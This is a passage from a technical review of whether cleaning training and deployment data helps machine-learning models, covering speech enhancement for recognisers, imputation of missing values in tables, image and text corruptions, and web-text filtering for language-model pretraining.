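A developer can also keep the noisy recordings and add cleaned copies of them. *Does Speech enhancement of publicly available data help build robust Speech Recognition* (Ghai, Ramanan and Mueller, 2020) tested this on audiobook recordings mixed with music and street noise. Adding the copies cut the error rate from 42% to 32% on noisy test audio and from 36% to 27% on clean test audio. Adding the original clean recordings instead gave rates of 33% and 24%, so the cleaned copies were nearly as useful as the originals. The study was small and used a weak recogniser, and some of the gain may have come just from training on more audio.

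A larger experiment at Facebook gave smaller gains. In *Dual Application of Speech Enhancement for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Pandey, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a recogniser on 2,000 hours of social media videos. It had error rates of 14.8% on clean test videos and 19.4% on noisy ones. Cleaning a random half of the training batches lowered these to 14.3% and 18.9%. Adding noise to half of the utterances instead lowered them to 14.1% and 18.6%, and doing both gave 13.7% and 18.0%. The team then added a penalty whenever the recogniser's predictions for the original and cleaned versions of a clip disagreed, which lowered the rates to 13.0% and 17.4%.

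Cleaned training data helped in these experiments even though neither team cleaned its test audio, contrary to a strict reading of the matching rule. The recognisers still trained on plenty of raw audio, so the cleaned copies added variety without creating a mismatch. Replacing the raw audio with cleaned audio, as Zorila and colleagues did with their distant recordings, is riskier than adding cleaned copies.

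### Joint training and selection

Usually, engineers train a cleaner to reproduce clean speech, and nothing in that training discourages it from removing sounds that a recogniser needs. Joint training connects the two networks and adjusts both to reduce recognition errors. Pandey and colleagues did this in stages, with the following word error rates:

| System | Clean videos | Noisy videos |
|---|---|---|
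| Recogniser alone | 14.8% | 19.4% |
| Larger recogniser alone | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Cleaner, with a recogniser trained from scratch on cleaned audio | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Cleaner, with a recogniser trained on raw and then cleaned audio | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| The same system after joint training | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| The same system with a selection module | 13.4% | 18.0% |

Training the recogniser from scratch on matched data gave worse results than using no cleaner. Starting from a recogniser trained on raw audio worked better. Similarly, Karafiát and colleagues got their best dinner-party results by training on varied data first and matched data last. Even with the raw-audio start, the system outperformed a recogniser of similar total size without a cleaner only when the cleaner and recogniser were trained jointly.

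The selection module decides how far to trust the cleaner in each small cell of time $t$ and frequency $f$. It outputs a number $p$ between 0 and 1 and blends the raw features $a$ with the cleaned features $\hat{a}$:

$$\bar{a}(t, f) = p(t, f)\, a(t, f) + \big(1 - p(t, f)\big)\, \hat{a}(t, f)$$

Here it added almost nothing, perhaps because joint training had already made the cleaner preserve useful sounds. The best system combined the cleaner and the module with training that used noise, cleaned copies and the consistency penalty, and it reached 12.6% and 17.1%. The same training without a cleaner at deployment gave 13.0% and 17.4%, so most of the cleaner's benefit came from using it to vary the training data.

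Combining raw and cleaned features helped more in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. On noisy Mandarin speech, joint training lowered the character error rate from 16.63% to 15.84%. Supplying the raw features as well lowered it to 14.91%, and a network that learned how to merge the two sets lowered it to 14.25%. The merging network also removed the harm to clean speech. Its error rate there was 9.48%, compared with 9.64% for a recogniser trained on clean and noisy speech and run without a cleaner. But blanking out random parts of the training data lowered that cleaner-free recogniser's error rate on noisy speech to 15.14%, better than joint training without the raw features.

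### Mixing the raw signal back in

The simplest remedy leaves both networks alone. It adds some of the raw recording $y$ to the cleaned signal:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{mix}} = (1 - \omega)\, \hat{s} + \omega\, y$$

Suppose a cleaned signal contains 90% of the speech, 20% of the noise and an artefact of size 0.3. An equal mix with the raw recording contains 95% of the speech, 60% of the noise and an artefact of size 0.15. The mix suits a recogniser trained on noisy speech better because it halves the artefact, even though it triples the noise.

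Iwamoto and colleagues proved that mixing nearly always raises the ratio of signal to artefact. Let $\hat{s}_0$ be the cleaned signal without its artefact. The raw recording has no artefact, so mixing multiplies the artefact's power by $(1 - \omega)^2$. The power of everything else becomes

$$(1 - \omega)^2 \lVert \hat{s}_0 \rVert^2 + \omega^2 \lVert y \rVert^2 + 2\omega(1 - \omega)\langle \hat{s}_0, y \rangle$$

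The first term alone would keep the ratio unchanged. The second is positive, and so is the third if the cleaned signal is positively correlated with the raw one, as it is for any reasonable cleaner. The ratio therefore rises. The proof does not cover word errors, and adding too much raw audio removes the benefit of cleaning. In the experiments on live CHiME-3 recordings, however, a wide range of amounts reduced errors by about 20% in relative terms. Ochiai and colleagues later reported error rates on those recordings of 28.7% for raw audio, 31.7% for cleaned audio and 22.5% for the mix.

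### The same cleaner with and without retraining

To settle whether deployment cleaning is harmful in itself, or harmful only to recognisers that have not trained on its output, one has to hold the cleaner and the recogniser's design fixed and vary the training data. Ochiai and colleagues did this on simulated recordings. The word error rates, in per cent, were:

| Training audio | Raw test audio | Cleaned | Cleaned, with raw audio mixed back in |
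|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 15.9 | 16.6 | 13.0 |
| Cleaned | 30.5 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Both | 15.5 | 13.7 | **12.3** |

Without retraining, the cleaner made recognition slightly worse. Training the recogniser on cleaned audio made the cleaner clearly helpful, but also made the recogniser very dependent on it. The recogniser trained on cleaned audio is better than the one trained on noisy audio only if the cleaner runs on more than about 80% of the speech. Training on both kinds of audio beat training on noisy audio alone in every column, although it used twice as many training utterances.

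Mixing some raw audio back into the cleaned audio also made the cleaner useful, without retraining the recogniser. The recogniser trained on noisy speech then had an error rate of 13.0%, against 12.9% for the retrained one. Results were similar with a second, weaker cleaner. On its own, this cleaner raised the noisy-trained recogniser's error rate from 15.9% to 26.3%. Retraining lowered the rate to 15.0%, and mixing without retraining lowered it to 14.6%.

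Ochiai and colleagues also swapped the two cleaners. A recogniser trained on the weaker cleaner's output still did well on the stronger cleaner's output, with an error rate of 13.5% compared with 12.9% for matched training. When they trained on the stronger cleaner's output and tested on the weaker's, the error rate was 22.8%, compared with 15.0% for matched training. This agrees with the dinner-party experiment, in which training on audio cleaner than the test audio usually did more harm than training on noisier audio.

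These tests used a traditional recogniser trained on 30,000 simulated utterances. Ochiai and colleagues report that artefacts also affect a much larger recogniser built on a pre-trained network, but retraining might matter less for a model such as Whisper, which already works well on noisy audio. A direct test would fine-tune three copies of Whisper on the same medical recordings: one on raw audio, one on MetricGAN+ output and one on both. All three need fine-tuning because otherwise a gain could come from learning medical vocabulary. Each copy would then transcribe raw, cleaned and mixed audio. Suppose the copy trained on cleaned audio did best on cleaned audio, but made more errors there than the raw-trained copy made on raw audio. The matching rule would then hold, and the right decision would be to remove the denoiser.

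## Does the speech result hold for tables, images and translation?

Speech researchers could test the matching rule properly because they trained several recognisers and ran each one on several kinds of audio. Most experiments on tables, images and translation cover only two or three of the four combinations of raw or cleaned training data with raw or cleaned test data, so they show less about the rule.

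### What CleanML compared

The CleanML study by Li and colleagues covers 14 real datasets and five types of error: missing values, outliers, duplicates, wrong labels, and inconsistencies such as "CA" and "California" in the same column. The team trained seven kinds of classifier with and without automatic cleaning. It repeated every experiment on 20 random splits of the data and used statistical tests to decide whether cleaning had made a difference. These are the shares of experiments with each outcome:

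| Error type | Cleaning helped | No significant difference | Cleaning harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistencies | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

These figures, except those for missing values, pool two comparisons. One varies the training data and uses cleaned test data, comparing $E(0, D)$ with $E(T, D)$. The other varies the test data and uses cleaned training data, comparing $E(T, 0)$ with $E(T, D)$. Li and colleagues do not report how cleaned and uncleaned training data compare on dirty test data, $E(T, 0)$ against $E(0, 0)$. They considered it, but chose cleaned test data because researchers usually evaluate models that way. A developer who cannot clean deployment inputs needs the omitted comparison. In the dinner-party experiment, cleaning the training audio did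 harm when the test audio was left uncleaned.

The second comparison may also exaggerate the value of cleaning at deployment. Cleaning only the training data creates a mismatch with the dirty test data, so part of the gain from cleaning the test data too could come from removing that mismatch.

For wrong labels, the study separately reports the effects of cleaning test and training labels. Cleaning the test labels helped in 75% of experiments, but this only corrects the answers used to score the model, and a deployed model has no labels to clean. Cleaning the training labels helped in 19% of experiments and did harm in 22%, partly because the automatic tool made its own mistakes.

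The results for missing values come closest to a test of matching. Most of these classifiers cannot use a row with an empty cell, so "uncleaned" training data means data without the incomplete rows. The team always filled the gaps in the test data. Filling the gaps in the training data as well did better than deleting the rows about twice as often as it did worse. This favours matching, although deletion also leaves fewer training examples. The simple method of filling gaps with a column's median or most common category helped in 64% of experiments, compared with 38% for HoloClean, an elaborate system that infers the most likely value from the rest of the table.

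### Training on clean tables and running on dirty ones

Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, made the comparison that CleanML left out. They introduced errors into the training data, the test data or both, in steps from 0% to 100% of the entries. Training data without these added errors therefore represents perfectly cleaned data.

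When the task was to predict a number, such as a house price, missing and inaccurate values in the test data did the most harm to models trained on clean data. Models whose training data had the same kind of damage did better. The reason is fairly clear for missing values, which the researchers replaced with an impossible placeholder, such as −1 for a person's age. A linear model trained on complete data multiplies −1 by its usual weight for age, as if it were a real age, while a model trained on data with placeholders can learn that −1 means the age is missing.

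Classifiers showed the same pattern for missing values, but the case for matching was weaker when values were inaccurate. Classifiers trained on clean data got worse gradually as the test data deteriorated, while several trained on noisy data failed abruptly once the noise was heavy, even when the test data was just as noisy. Heavy noise can hide the relation a model needs to learn, and matching the training data to the test data doesn't recover it.

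In *REIN* (2023), a benchmark of cleaning methods for tables, regression models did much better when they trained on dirty or repaired data and ran on clean data than the other way round. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because it also changes the test data, and clean test data is easier. In the earlier calculation with one noisy input, the same swap gives an error of 0.25 in one direction and 1.00 in the other, even though matching is the best choice in every column.

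### Filling gaps the same way at both ends

For missing values, there is a proof that matching can be optimal. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) illustrates the problem with one input $X$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an answer equal to $X^2$ plus random noise. Half of the inputs are missing at random. A model trained only on the complete rows learns to square its input. If the deployment system fills each gap with the column's average, 1/2, the model predicts 1/4. The best prediction for a missing input is the average of $X^2$, which is higher:

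$$\mathbb{E}[X^2] = \int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \frac{1}{3}$$

Now suppose the developer fills the training gaps with 1/2 as well. Real inputs of exactly 1/2 almost never occur, so nearly every training example with that value is a filled gap, and the average answer for these examples is 1/3. A flexible enough model learns to predict 1/3 at that point and to square every other input. The proof covers any constant, provided there is enough data and the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value.

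The constant has to be the same in training and deployment. If the deployment system instead used the average of its own recent inputs, say 0.52, the model would treat it as a real measurement and predict 0.27. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) calls this kind of mismatch "imputation shift" and points out that an earlier benchmark introduced it by filling the gaps in its training and test sets separately.

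Matching works here because the model can distinguish filled gaps from real values. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) shows that, with unlimited data, filling gaps with a fixed rule gives the best possible predictions only if the model can make this distinction. It can't if a developer fills the gaps in a yes-or-no column with "no", because the filled entries are identical to the real "no" entries. Filling the gaps with a separate category called "missing" solves the problem.

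Missing values can be informative. *BoostClean* (Krishnan, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) describes a sales database in which the number of employees is missing for exactly one of the two groups a model has to tell apart. Filling those gaps would remove a perfect predictor of the group, so it could be better to leave the column alone.

A more sophisticated deployment cleaner can make matching unnecessary. Multiple imputation fills a gap many times with plausible values, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. In the example, the average of the squares is 1/3, so a model trained only on complete rows gives the right answer. But the deployment system then needs the distribution of the missing value given the other columns.

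How accurately a method guesses the missing values seems to matter much less. Le Morvan and Varoquaux randomly removed 20% or 50% of the entries in 19 datasets and compared four ways of filling the gaps, using the same method on the training and test data. Better guesses helped simple neural networks but hardly helped XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and made the best predictions overall. Adding columns that mark which entries were missing also improved predictions, even though random gaps carry no information about the answer.

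Medical researchers have reached a similar rule for models that estimate a patient's risk. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) compared ways of handling missing data in simulations and on records of lung surgery. They conclude that if doctors will use a model on incomplete records, developers should fill the gaps the same way when they build the model and when they evaluate it. A mismatch in the evaluation data is easy to overlook because it distorts the estimate of the model's accuracy without changing the model. If the model will run only on complete records, the researchers recommend multiple imputation at both stages.

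Their paper also describes a cleaning method that cannot run at deployment. Statisticians usually include the outcome when they perform multiple imputation, so a patient's later death could help fill in a missing blood test. The outcome is known for old records but not for a new patient, so Tsvetanova and colleagues also tested a version without it, which can run in both training and deployment.

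### When the rate of missing entries changes

Even when training and deployment data are processed identically, which values are missing may change. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, found that a US healthcare provider's records listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while regional data put the true figure between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, and the records did not distinguish them from unvaccinated people. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded vaccination rate would change suddenly, even if the true rate stayed the same.

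Suppose that 80% of patients are vaccinated, and that severe illness affects 1% of them and 4% of the others. If the old records capture half of the vaccinated patients, two thirds of the patients without a vaccination record are vaccinated, and the average risk in that group is 2%. If the new form captures 95% of vaccinated patients, only a sixth of the patients without a record are vaccinated, and the average risk rises to 3.5%. The better records have caused a conditional shift, so a model trained on the old records will underestimate the risk for patients without a vaccination record.

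Marking the gaps prevents this. Zhou and colleagues prove that with missing entries marked, a change in how often entries are missing is only a covariate shift, as long as the gaps are random or depend only on columns that are always complete. A model still needs enough examples to learn the right answer for each combination of values and gaps, and ten columns that can each be empty allow 1,024 patterns of gaps.

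Without markers, a developer can sometimes match the training data to deployment by making it worse. Let $q_s$ be the share of training records with a positive entry in some column, and $q_t$ the share in deployment. If $q_t$ is lower, the developer erases a random fraction of the positive training entries:

$$r = 1 - \frac{q_t}{q_s}$$

If 76% of training records and 40% of deployment records list a vaccination, the developer erases about 47% of the vaccination entries in the training data. The developer doesn't need to know how many people are really vaccinated. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on bank records with artificial gaps and artificial answers. It cut XGBoost's error from 0.305 to 0.287 of the variance in the answers, matching that of a model trained on deployment data.

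Erasing entries can also increase error. In another test, two columns held identical information, but the first was mostly missing in training and the second was mostly missing in deployment. A linear model relied on the second column and did worse in deployment than always guessing the average. XGBoost learned to use whichever column had a value, and its error of 0.166 was as low as if it had trained on deployment data. Erasing most of the second column from the training data to match deployment raised XGBoost's error to 0.425, because this could not restore the missing values in the first.

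The adjustments did not help on real records from two hospitals either. When a linear model was trained to predict deaths at one hospital and then used at the other, it ranked patients better without the adjustments. The hospitals probably differed in more than their record-keeping, and the method cannot correct for those other differences.

### Image corruptions and object sizes

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort photographs into 16 categories and tested them on images with several kinds of added distortion. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat human observers on that kind, but generalised very poorly to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, performed at chance level (about 6%) on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount.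 The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, so a developer could easily believe that the training and deployment data matched when they did not.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how close the match has to be. Augmentation means training on altered copies of images. For each alteration $a$, they computed $f(a)$, the average change it causes in a network's internal features. They then measured the distance from a test corruption $c$ to the nearest alteration in the training scheme $A$:

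$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - f(c) \rVert$$

Error on the corruption tended to be lower when this distance was smaller. Several well-known augmentation schemes also did considerably worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in the standard benchmark. The use of the minimum distance suggests that a varied scheme may help even if it is far from the test corruption on average, because a few of its alterations are close.

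These results date from when most networks were trained on about a million images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found that the best models, some trained on hundreds of millions of images, beat people on most of the distorted test sets. As with Whisper, the quantity and variety of training data increased together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

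A mismatch can also come from ordinary preparation of the images. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) described an example in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. Standard training code cuts out a random part of each photograph, covering between 8% and 100% of its area, and resizes it to 224 pixels across. Standard test code shrinks the whole photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224. For a square photograph, if the training crop covers a fraction $a$ of the area, then

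$$\frac{\text{object's size in testing}}{\text{object's size in training}} = \frac{256}{224}\sqrt{a}$$

Objects look on average about a fifth smaller in testing than in training, a ratio of about 0.81. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 288 pixels across brings the average ratio to 1.04, and it raised a standard network's accuracy from 77.0% to 78.4% without retraining. The network had been trained on 224-pixel images, so matching the size of the objects mattered more than matching the size of the images.

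Training images can also be worse than deployment images without much loss of accuracy. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *The Bearable Lightness of Big Data*, compressed data from a simulated hydrogen flame, trained a network on it to identify regions of the flame, and tested the network on uncompressed data. Average accuracy stayed near 87% until compression changed values by more than 20%. When the team also computed the training labels from the compressed data, accuracy held only for changes of up to 10%. Simulated flames are very different from photographs, but the greater harm from bad labels fits with Whisper's strict filtering of transcripts.

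### Misspellings and bad translations

Spelling errors hurt translation systems of the late 2010s about as much as noise hurt image networks. Belinkov and Bisk (2018), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, swapped letters, scrambled words, imitated typing slips and inserted real human mistakes. Systems trained on clean text failed on sentences that people could read easily. Training on one kind of error helped with that kind but little with the others, and artificial errors did not prepare a system for real ones. Training on a mixture gave the best results overall. Correcting the spelling before translation recovered only part of the lost quality.

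*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) examines errors in the training data alone. Khayrallah and Koehn measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Adding unfiltered web data to a German–English training set raised the score of an older statistical system by 1.2 points but lowered that of a neural system by 9.9. The most damaging sentence pairs had German on both sides. Adding such pairs equal to 5% of the original data lowered the neural system's score by more than nine points, because the system learned to copy its input instead of translating it.

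Filtering out these pairs makes sense whatever the deployment text looks like, for the same reason that Whisper's developers filtered its transcripts.

Current language models handle misspelt input much better. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within each word and asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences. GPT-4 removed about 95% of the differences between the scrambled sentences and the originals. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) found that recent translation and language models were far more robust to many kinds of noise than older systems, even ones that translated clean text equally well. The developers of the open models they tested had used no special techniques to make them robust. Web text contains plenty of misspellings, so these models had probably already trained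 on text like their deployment inputs.

### Where tables and text differ from speech

In all three fields, as in speech, training on clean inputs did harm when the deployment inputs were noisy. The dinner-party experiment's other main result, that cleaning both training and deployment inputs beats cleaning neither, is much less clear in these fields. Guided source separation used extra microphones, but a program that fills gaps in a table usually works from the same information as the model, which may be why better guesses helped XGBoost so little. Similarly, a spelling corrector that cleans text for a large language model works from much the same information as the model.

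A database can also mark which cells in a table are empty, whereas a recording rarely shows exactly which sounds the noise has hidden. A speech recogniser has to infer this from the audio.

Most of the image and translation experiments, and many of those on tables, also started with clean data and added errors, so their "cleaned" training data was perfect. Real cleaners make mistakes. In CleanML, for example, programs for removing duplicates often deleted records that were not duplicates. None of these experiments ran a real cleaner at several strengths on both the training and the deployment data, as Zorila and colleagues did for speech.

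## Does low-quality text harm a language model or teach it something?

Developers of language models clean their training data far more heavily than speech researchers do. One widely used pipeline discards about 98% of the web text it starts with. But a deployed chatbot has to answer whatever its users type, including typos and half-finished sentences. Strictly matching training data to deployment would therefore require much weaker filtering. Filtering also leaves a model with less text to learn from, and how much that matters depends on the model's size and how long it trains.

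### How developers filter web text

Most of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers extract the text from each page's code, then filter it with fixed rules and learned classifiers. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran five standard filters on a random sample of 670 million tokens.

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
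|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a small classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents with few duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Documents that pass the three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Documents that also survive the removal of duplicates and score well with a quality classifier | 2.1% |

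If the English, repetition and stop-word filters worked independently, only about 6% of the text would pass all three. The RefinedWeb rules include all three and still keep 13%, so a page that fails one filter tends to fail others.

To build a quality classifier, developers collect a small set of writing they consider good. The DCLM team used explanations from a Reddit forum and synthetic instructions for chatbots. The classifier learns to tell this set from ordinary web text, and developers keep the documents it scores highest. In a newer method, developers use a large language model to grade some documents, then train a smaller model to predict the grades. Some developers also use quality scores to decide when a model trains on a document. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that applies fixed rules, then sorts web text into quality tiers for different phases of training.

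### Filtering on a limited budget

As the calculation with common and rare examples showed, filtering is easiest to justify when developers have more data than they can train on. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. Models trained on the highest-scoring documents did better across eight common tests than models trained on a random sample. Filtering helped even though the source collections included C4 and FineWeb, which their creators had already filtered.

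The case for filtering weakens once the model has to repeat the filtered data. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million pairs from the web and used a popular filter to keep the 10% whose captions best fit the images. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered pairs was ahead by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered pairs was ahead. By then, the first model had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times, and the second only three or four times.

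Goyal and colleagues assume that error falls with the number of examples $n$ as $y = an^b + d$, where $b$ is negative. The larger $b$ is in size, the more useful the data. They then let $b$ decay each time the model repeats an example:

$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the model has already trained on a pair, and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves $b$. Suppose $b$ starts three times as large for filtered pairs as for unfiltered ones, and $\tau$ is 4. After seven repeats, a filtered pair is less useful than an unfiltered pair the model has never trained on. How strictly to filter therefore depends on the training budget. In one set of experiments, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best with 32 million training samples, and keeping the top 40% did with 640 million.

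Language models show a similar trade-off. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that up to ten passes over heavily filtered text can beat one pass over a collection ten times as large, if developers adjust the training recipe. But in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 32 passes over the filtered dataset DCLM-Baseline gave worse results in their small models than one pass over unfiltered text. They expect that a filter of intermediate strictness would beat both.

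Jha and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have recently become the dominant design. Their performance began to suffer after about four passes over the same data, compared with eight for ordinary dense models. A strict filter that forces developers to repeat data may therefore harm a mixture-of-experts model more.

### Training on the unfiltered web

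Mohri and colleagues asked what happens when compute is no obstacle. For each dataset $D$, they looked for the lowest loss that any number of parameters $M$ and training steps $N$ could achieve:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(D) = \min_{M, N}\, \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\big)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure and $\ell$ is the loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In practice, the team increased $M$ and $N$ until the improvements levelled off or its computing budget ran out. Across the experiments, the pools of unfiltered text ranged from 0.67 to 10 billion tokens and the models from 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

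The main comparison used the 670-million-token sample and its five filtered versions. Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on the versions from the four milder filters, and the gap seemed unlikely ever to close. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version after enough training, and larger models reached this point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

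The DCLM filter left only about 14 million tokens, so it might have done poorly because the dataset was so small. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The unfiltered text and the milder filters still did better than DCLM.

"Low-quality" is a loose description of the text the filters removed. Nearly three quarters of the sample failed the English filter, and much of that was presumably ordinary writing in other languages. The comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from this writing and how much came from spam or garbled pages.

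### Shuffled words and random strings

To test text that was certainly bad, the team added two kinds of junk to the sample: random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters, and extra web pages with their words shuffled.

Random strings and shuffled pages both raised the loss of the smallest model. In larger models, random strings did less harm, and adding an amount equal to 20% of the sample improved performance. Shuffled pages helped much more. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters had a lower loss with shuffled pages added than with the original sample alone. This held for every amount except the largest, eight times the size of the sample, which Mohri and colleagues expect would also have helped with longer training.

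They suggest that shuffled text still carries information because related words stay together. A scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still links France with Paris. Some of the gain may also have come from less repetition. After 11 billion tokens, a model trained on the sample alone had gone through it about 16 times, while a model also trained on twice as much shuffled text had gone through the sample only five or six times. But adding large amounts of random strings reduces repetition too, without the same benefit, so the content of the shuffled pages probably mattered.

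The shuffled pages did have a drawback. At the start of a document, nothing yet indicates whether the words will be in order. When the team measured the loss on the first token only, the advantage of adding shuffled text disappeared.

### Why larger models tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can process junk with components that do not interfere with the ones it uses for good text. They illustrate this with a linear model that predicts a vector $y$ from an input $x$ as $UV^\top x$. The rank $r$, the number of columns in $U$ and $V$, limits how many separate patterns the model can store.

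The data comes from several tasks, each with one pattern. Their inputs point in directions at right angles to one another, so a model can always tell which task an input belongs to. With unlimited data, the lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_\rho$ are the strengths of the patterns in the data. More common tasks produce stronger patterns.

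Suppose 80% of the data follows a junk pattern and 20% follows a useful one, and the two patterns are of equal size and have orthogonal outputs. Then $\sigma_1^2 = 0.8$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 0.2$. A model of rank 1 gets the lowest error by learning the junk pattern, so it learns nothing about the useful one unless the junk is filtered out. A model of rank 2 learns both patterns, so filtering doesn't help it.

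This explains why junk might be harmless to a large model, but not why it would help. In the linear model, data from one task carries no information about any other, so removing the junk could never make the predictions worse.

### Odd inputs and wrong answers

In the linear model, junk never contradicts the useful data. Mohri and colleagues expect data that does contradict it to be much more harmful. A page of shuffled words is an unusual input, and a large model can learn to treat it separately. But if enough pages state that the capital of France is Copenhagen, a model of any size will learn the wrong capital. Large models should therefore cope well with covariate shift but not with conditional shift. This remains a hypothesis, because the team did not train any models on added false statements.

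To check how common false statements are in web text, researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and asked a language model whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, the figures were 5.89 and 0.00. Most pages did neither. The search covered only a few subjects with distinctive keywords, so it provides little evidence about topics on which misinformation is common.

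A simple calculation, adapted from the paper's appendix, shows when a filter helps with facts. Suppose that a model's confidence in the right answer equals $p$, the share of relevant training examples that give it. If a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the right examples and $b$ of the wrong ones, the share becomes

$$p' = \frac{ap}{ap + b(1 - p)}$$

This is an improvement only if $a$ is larger than $b$. In the medical genetics figures, $p$ is about 92%. A filter that kept half of the right examples and a quarter of the wrong ones would raise it to 96%. One that kept 2% of the right examples and 4% of the wrong ones would lower it to 86%. A classifier that judges style could easily keep a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones if the false pages were well written.

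Occasional errors do little harm when correct answers outnumber them, and removing them can even discard information. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, studied datasets in which $m$ people label each example. Developers usually clean such data by keeping only the majority vote. The alternative is to train on all the labels, including the wrong ones. For a simple classifier, the paper derives how the variance of the learned boundary between classes changes with $m$:

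| | Trained on all labels | Trained on majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes the labelling process correctly | Falls as $1/m$ | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| The model describes it incorrectly | Does not fall | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ |

Training on majority votes also makes a classifier overconfident. If each person has a 70% chance of labelling a blurry photograph correctly, the majority of five will be right 84% of the time, and the classifier will learn the 84% figure rather than the 70%.

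In an experiment with 108 photographs of two similar bird species, each labelled by 39 people, training on all the labels gave fewer errors and better-calibrated confidence. The same was true for 441 ambiguous images from a larger collection. On the full collection it made little difference, because the labellers all agreed on more than 80% of the images.

Mohri and colleagues see a parallel between their results and those of Cheng and colleagues. Cleaning protects a model that cannot represent the noise in its data, but it deprives a more capable model of information. The parallel is loose, because Cheng and colleagues studied noisy answers, whereas most web filters remove unusual inputs.

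The distinction between inputs and answers may also explain why strict filtering still seems to help in fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples of good responses. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports an average score of 68.83 after fine-tuning on 1.145 million strictly filtered examples, compared with 67.98 for 1.833 million that passed a looser filter. The gain was small, and the score on one mathematics test fell by 2.2 points.

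### Projecting to the whole of Common Crawl

A 670-million-token sample is tiny beside the 240 trillion tokens in the Common Crawl collection that Mohri and colleagues drew on, so they tested how the result changes with scale. They measured how much training a model needed on unfiltered text to outperform one trained on the RefinedWeb version. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large thus took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes, while a model with 80 million parameters overtook the filtered version on the smallest pool but never on the largest.

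The team then extrapolated to the full collection, using the standard estimate that training $M$ parameters on $N$ tokens takes $6NM$ arithmetic operations. One projection assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and another assumed four passes over the data. In both, the crossover falls near $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times the team's figure of $5 \times 10^{26}$ for the largest known training runs, and ten times one forecast for 2030.

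The projections agree closely but imply very different training runs. At $10^{30}$ operations, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 passes over the collection, while four passes imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both projections extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large, and neither covers the stricter DCLM filter.

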